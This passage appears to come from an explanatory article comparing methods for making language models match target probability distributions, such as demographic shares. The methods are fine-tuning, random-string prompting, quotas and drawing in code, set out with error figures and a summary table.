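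Training the first version took about an hour on one graphics processor and hardly changed the model's scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction-following. The version trained on opinions lost about two percentage points on the knowledge test. Arabi and colleagues also trained the model directly on the correct probabilities. That brought it closer to the distributions used in training, but lowered its scores by ten points on the knowledge test and 23 on instruction-following. They had not tuned this method to protect the model's other abilities, so a more careful version might reduce them less.

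Rewarding variety for its own sake made the errors worse, raising the first figure in the table from 0.48 to 0.66. When trained on a single target, the model learned that target and ignored the numbers in later prompts. A model trained only on requests for half women and half men might therefore produce an even split when a user asks for 90% women.

Most users can't retrain the models they use because they don't have access to the weights. The reward also requires a list of possible answers, so it suits a gender or race field better than free text. Arabi and colleagues did not ask the model to choose anyone's gender or race.

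### Why the random-string results look so much better

Arabi and colleagues' best method without training, which used an ideal temperature for each target, removed only 19% of the error on the five new types of distribution. Misaki and Akiba's random string, which requires only a prompt, removed about 74% of GPT-4o's error on the 30–70 target and 81% on the nine-option target. We calculated these two percentages after subtracting the random number generator's error from Misaki and Akiba's TV figures, to make the measures comparable.

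The gap exists mainly because Arabi and colleagues did not test String Seed of Thought. They put a random string in the prompt but required the model to give only an answer, so it had no room to compute anything from the string. Using a new string in each call worked no better than using the same one every time.

Misaki and Akiba's method was unreliable on small models. With Qwen3-1.7B, it cut the divergence on the 30–70 target by 88% but made the divergence on the fair coin five times as large. On the nine-option target, it cut the divergence by 24%, compared with 70–96% for the five larger models. Size is not the only factor, since the reduction on that target was 46% with Nemotron-Qwen-1.5B, a similarly small model trained for reasoning.

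Arabi and colleagues also set harder targets. Some of their prompts described a process, such as rolling several dice and keeping the highest, from which the model had to work out the probabilities. Misaki and Akiba's prompts stated the share of every option, as an explicit demographic instruction does.

The 19% figure describes a small model that has to answer immediately, so it is not a limit on what prompts can achieve. Misaki and Akiba's results are the better guide for a large model that can reason before answering, although nobody has compared the random string with Arabi and colleagues' training on the same model and targets.

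### Requirements and remaining error

The errors in this table come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. "Separate calls" means the model can write each person without seeing the others.

| Method | What it needs | Separate calls | Remaining error (TV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups drawn in code | A share for each combination and a short program | Yes | 0.01 from rounding in the 100-profile example, plus any profiles that ignore the named group |
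| Quotas in a list | An answer short enough to hold everyone | No | 0.03 for GPT-4o's lists of 20 |
| Probabilities from the model, draws in code | A short program and accurate figures | Yes | 0.03 when the prompt states the shares; 0.22 for GPT-4o's estimates of survey answers |
| Random string | A capable model with room to calculate | Yes | 0.04–0.13 for a 30–70 split; 0.11–0.25 for nine options |
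| Varied wording | Several versions of the prompt | Yes | 0.36 for GPT-4o on survey answers |
| Training | Access to the weights and a graphics processor | Yes | 0.03–0.04 above chance on new urn and survey questions; 0.38 on new types of distribution |

None of these methods chooses the target. Even when the model supplies the percentages, someone has to decide which population they should describe.
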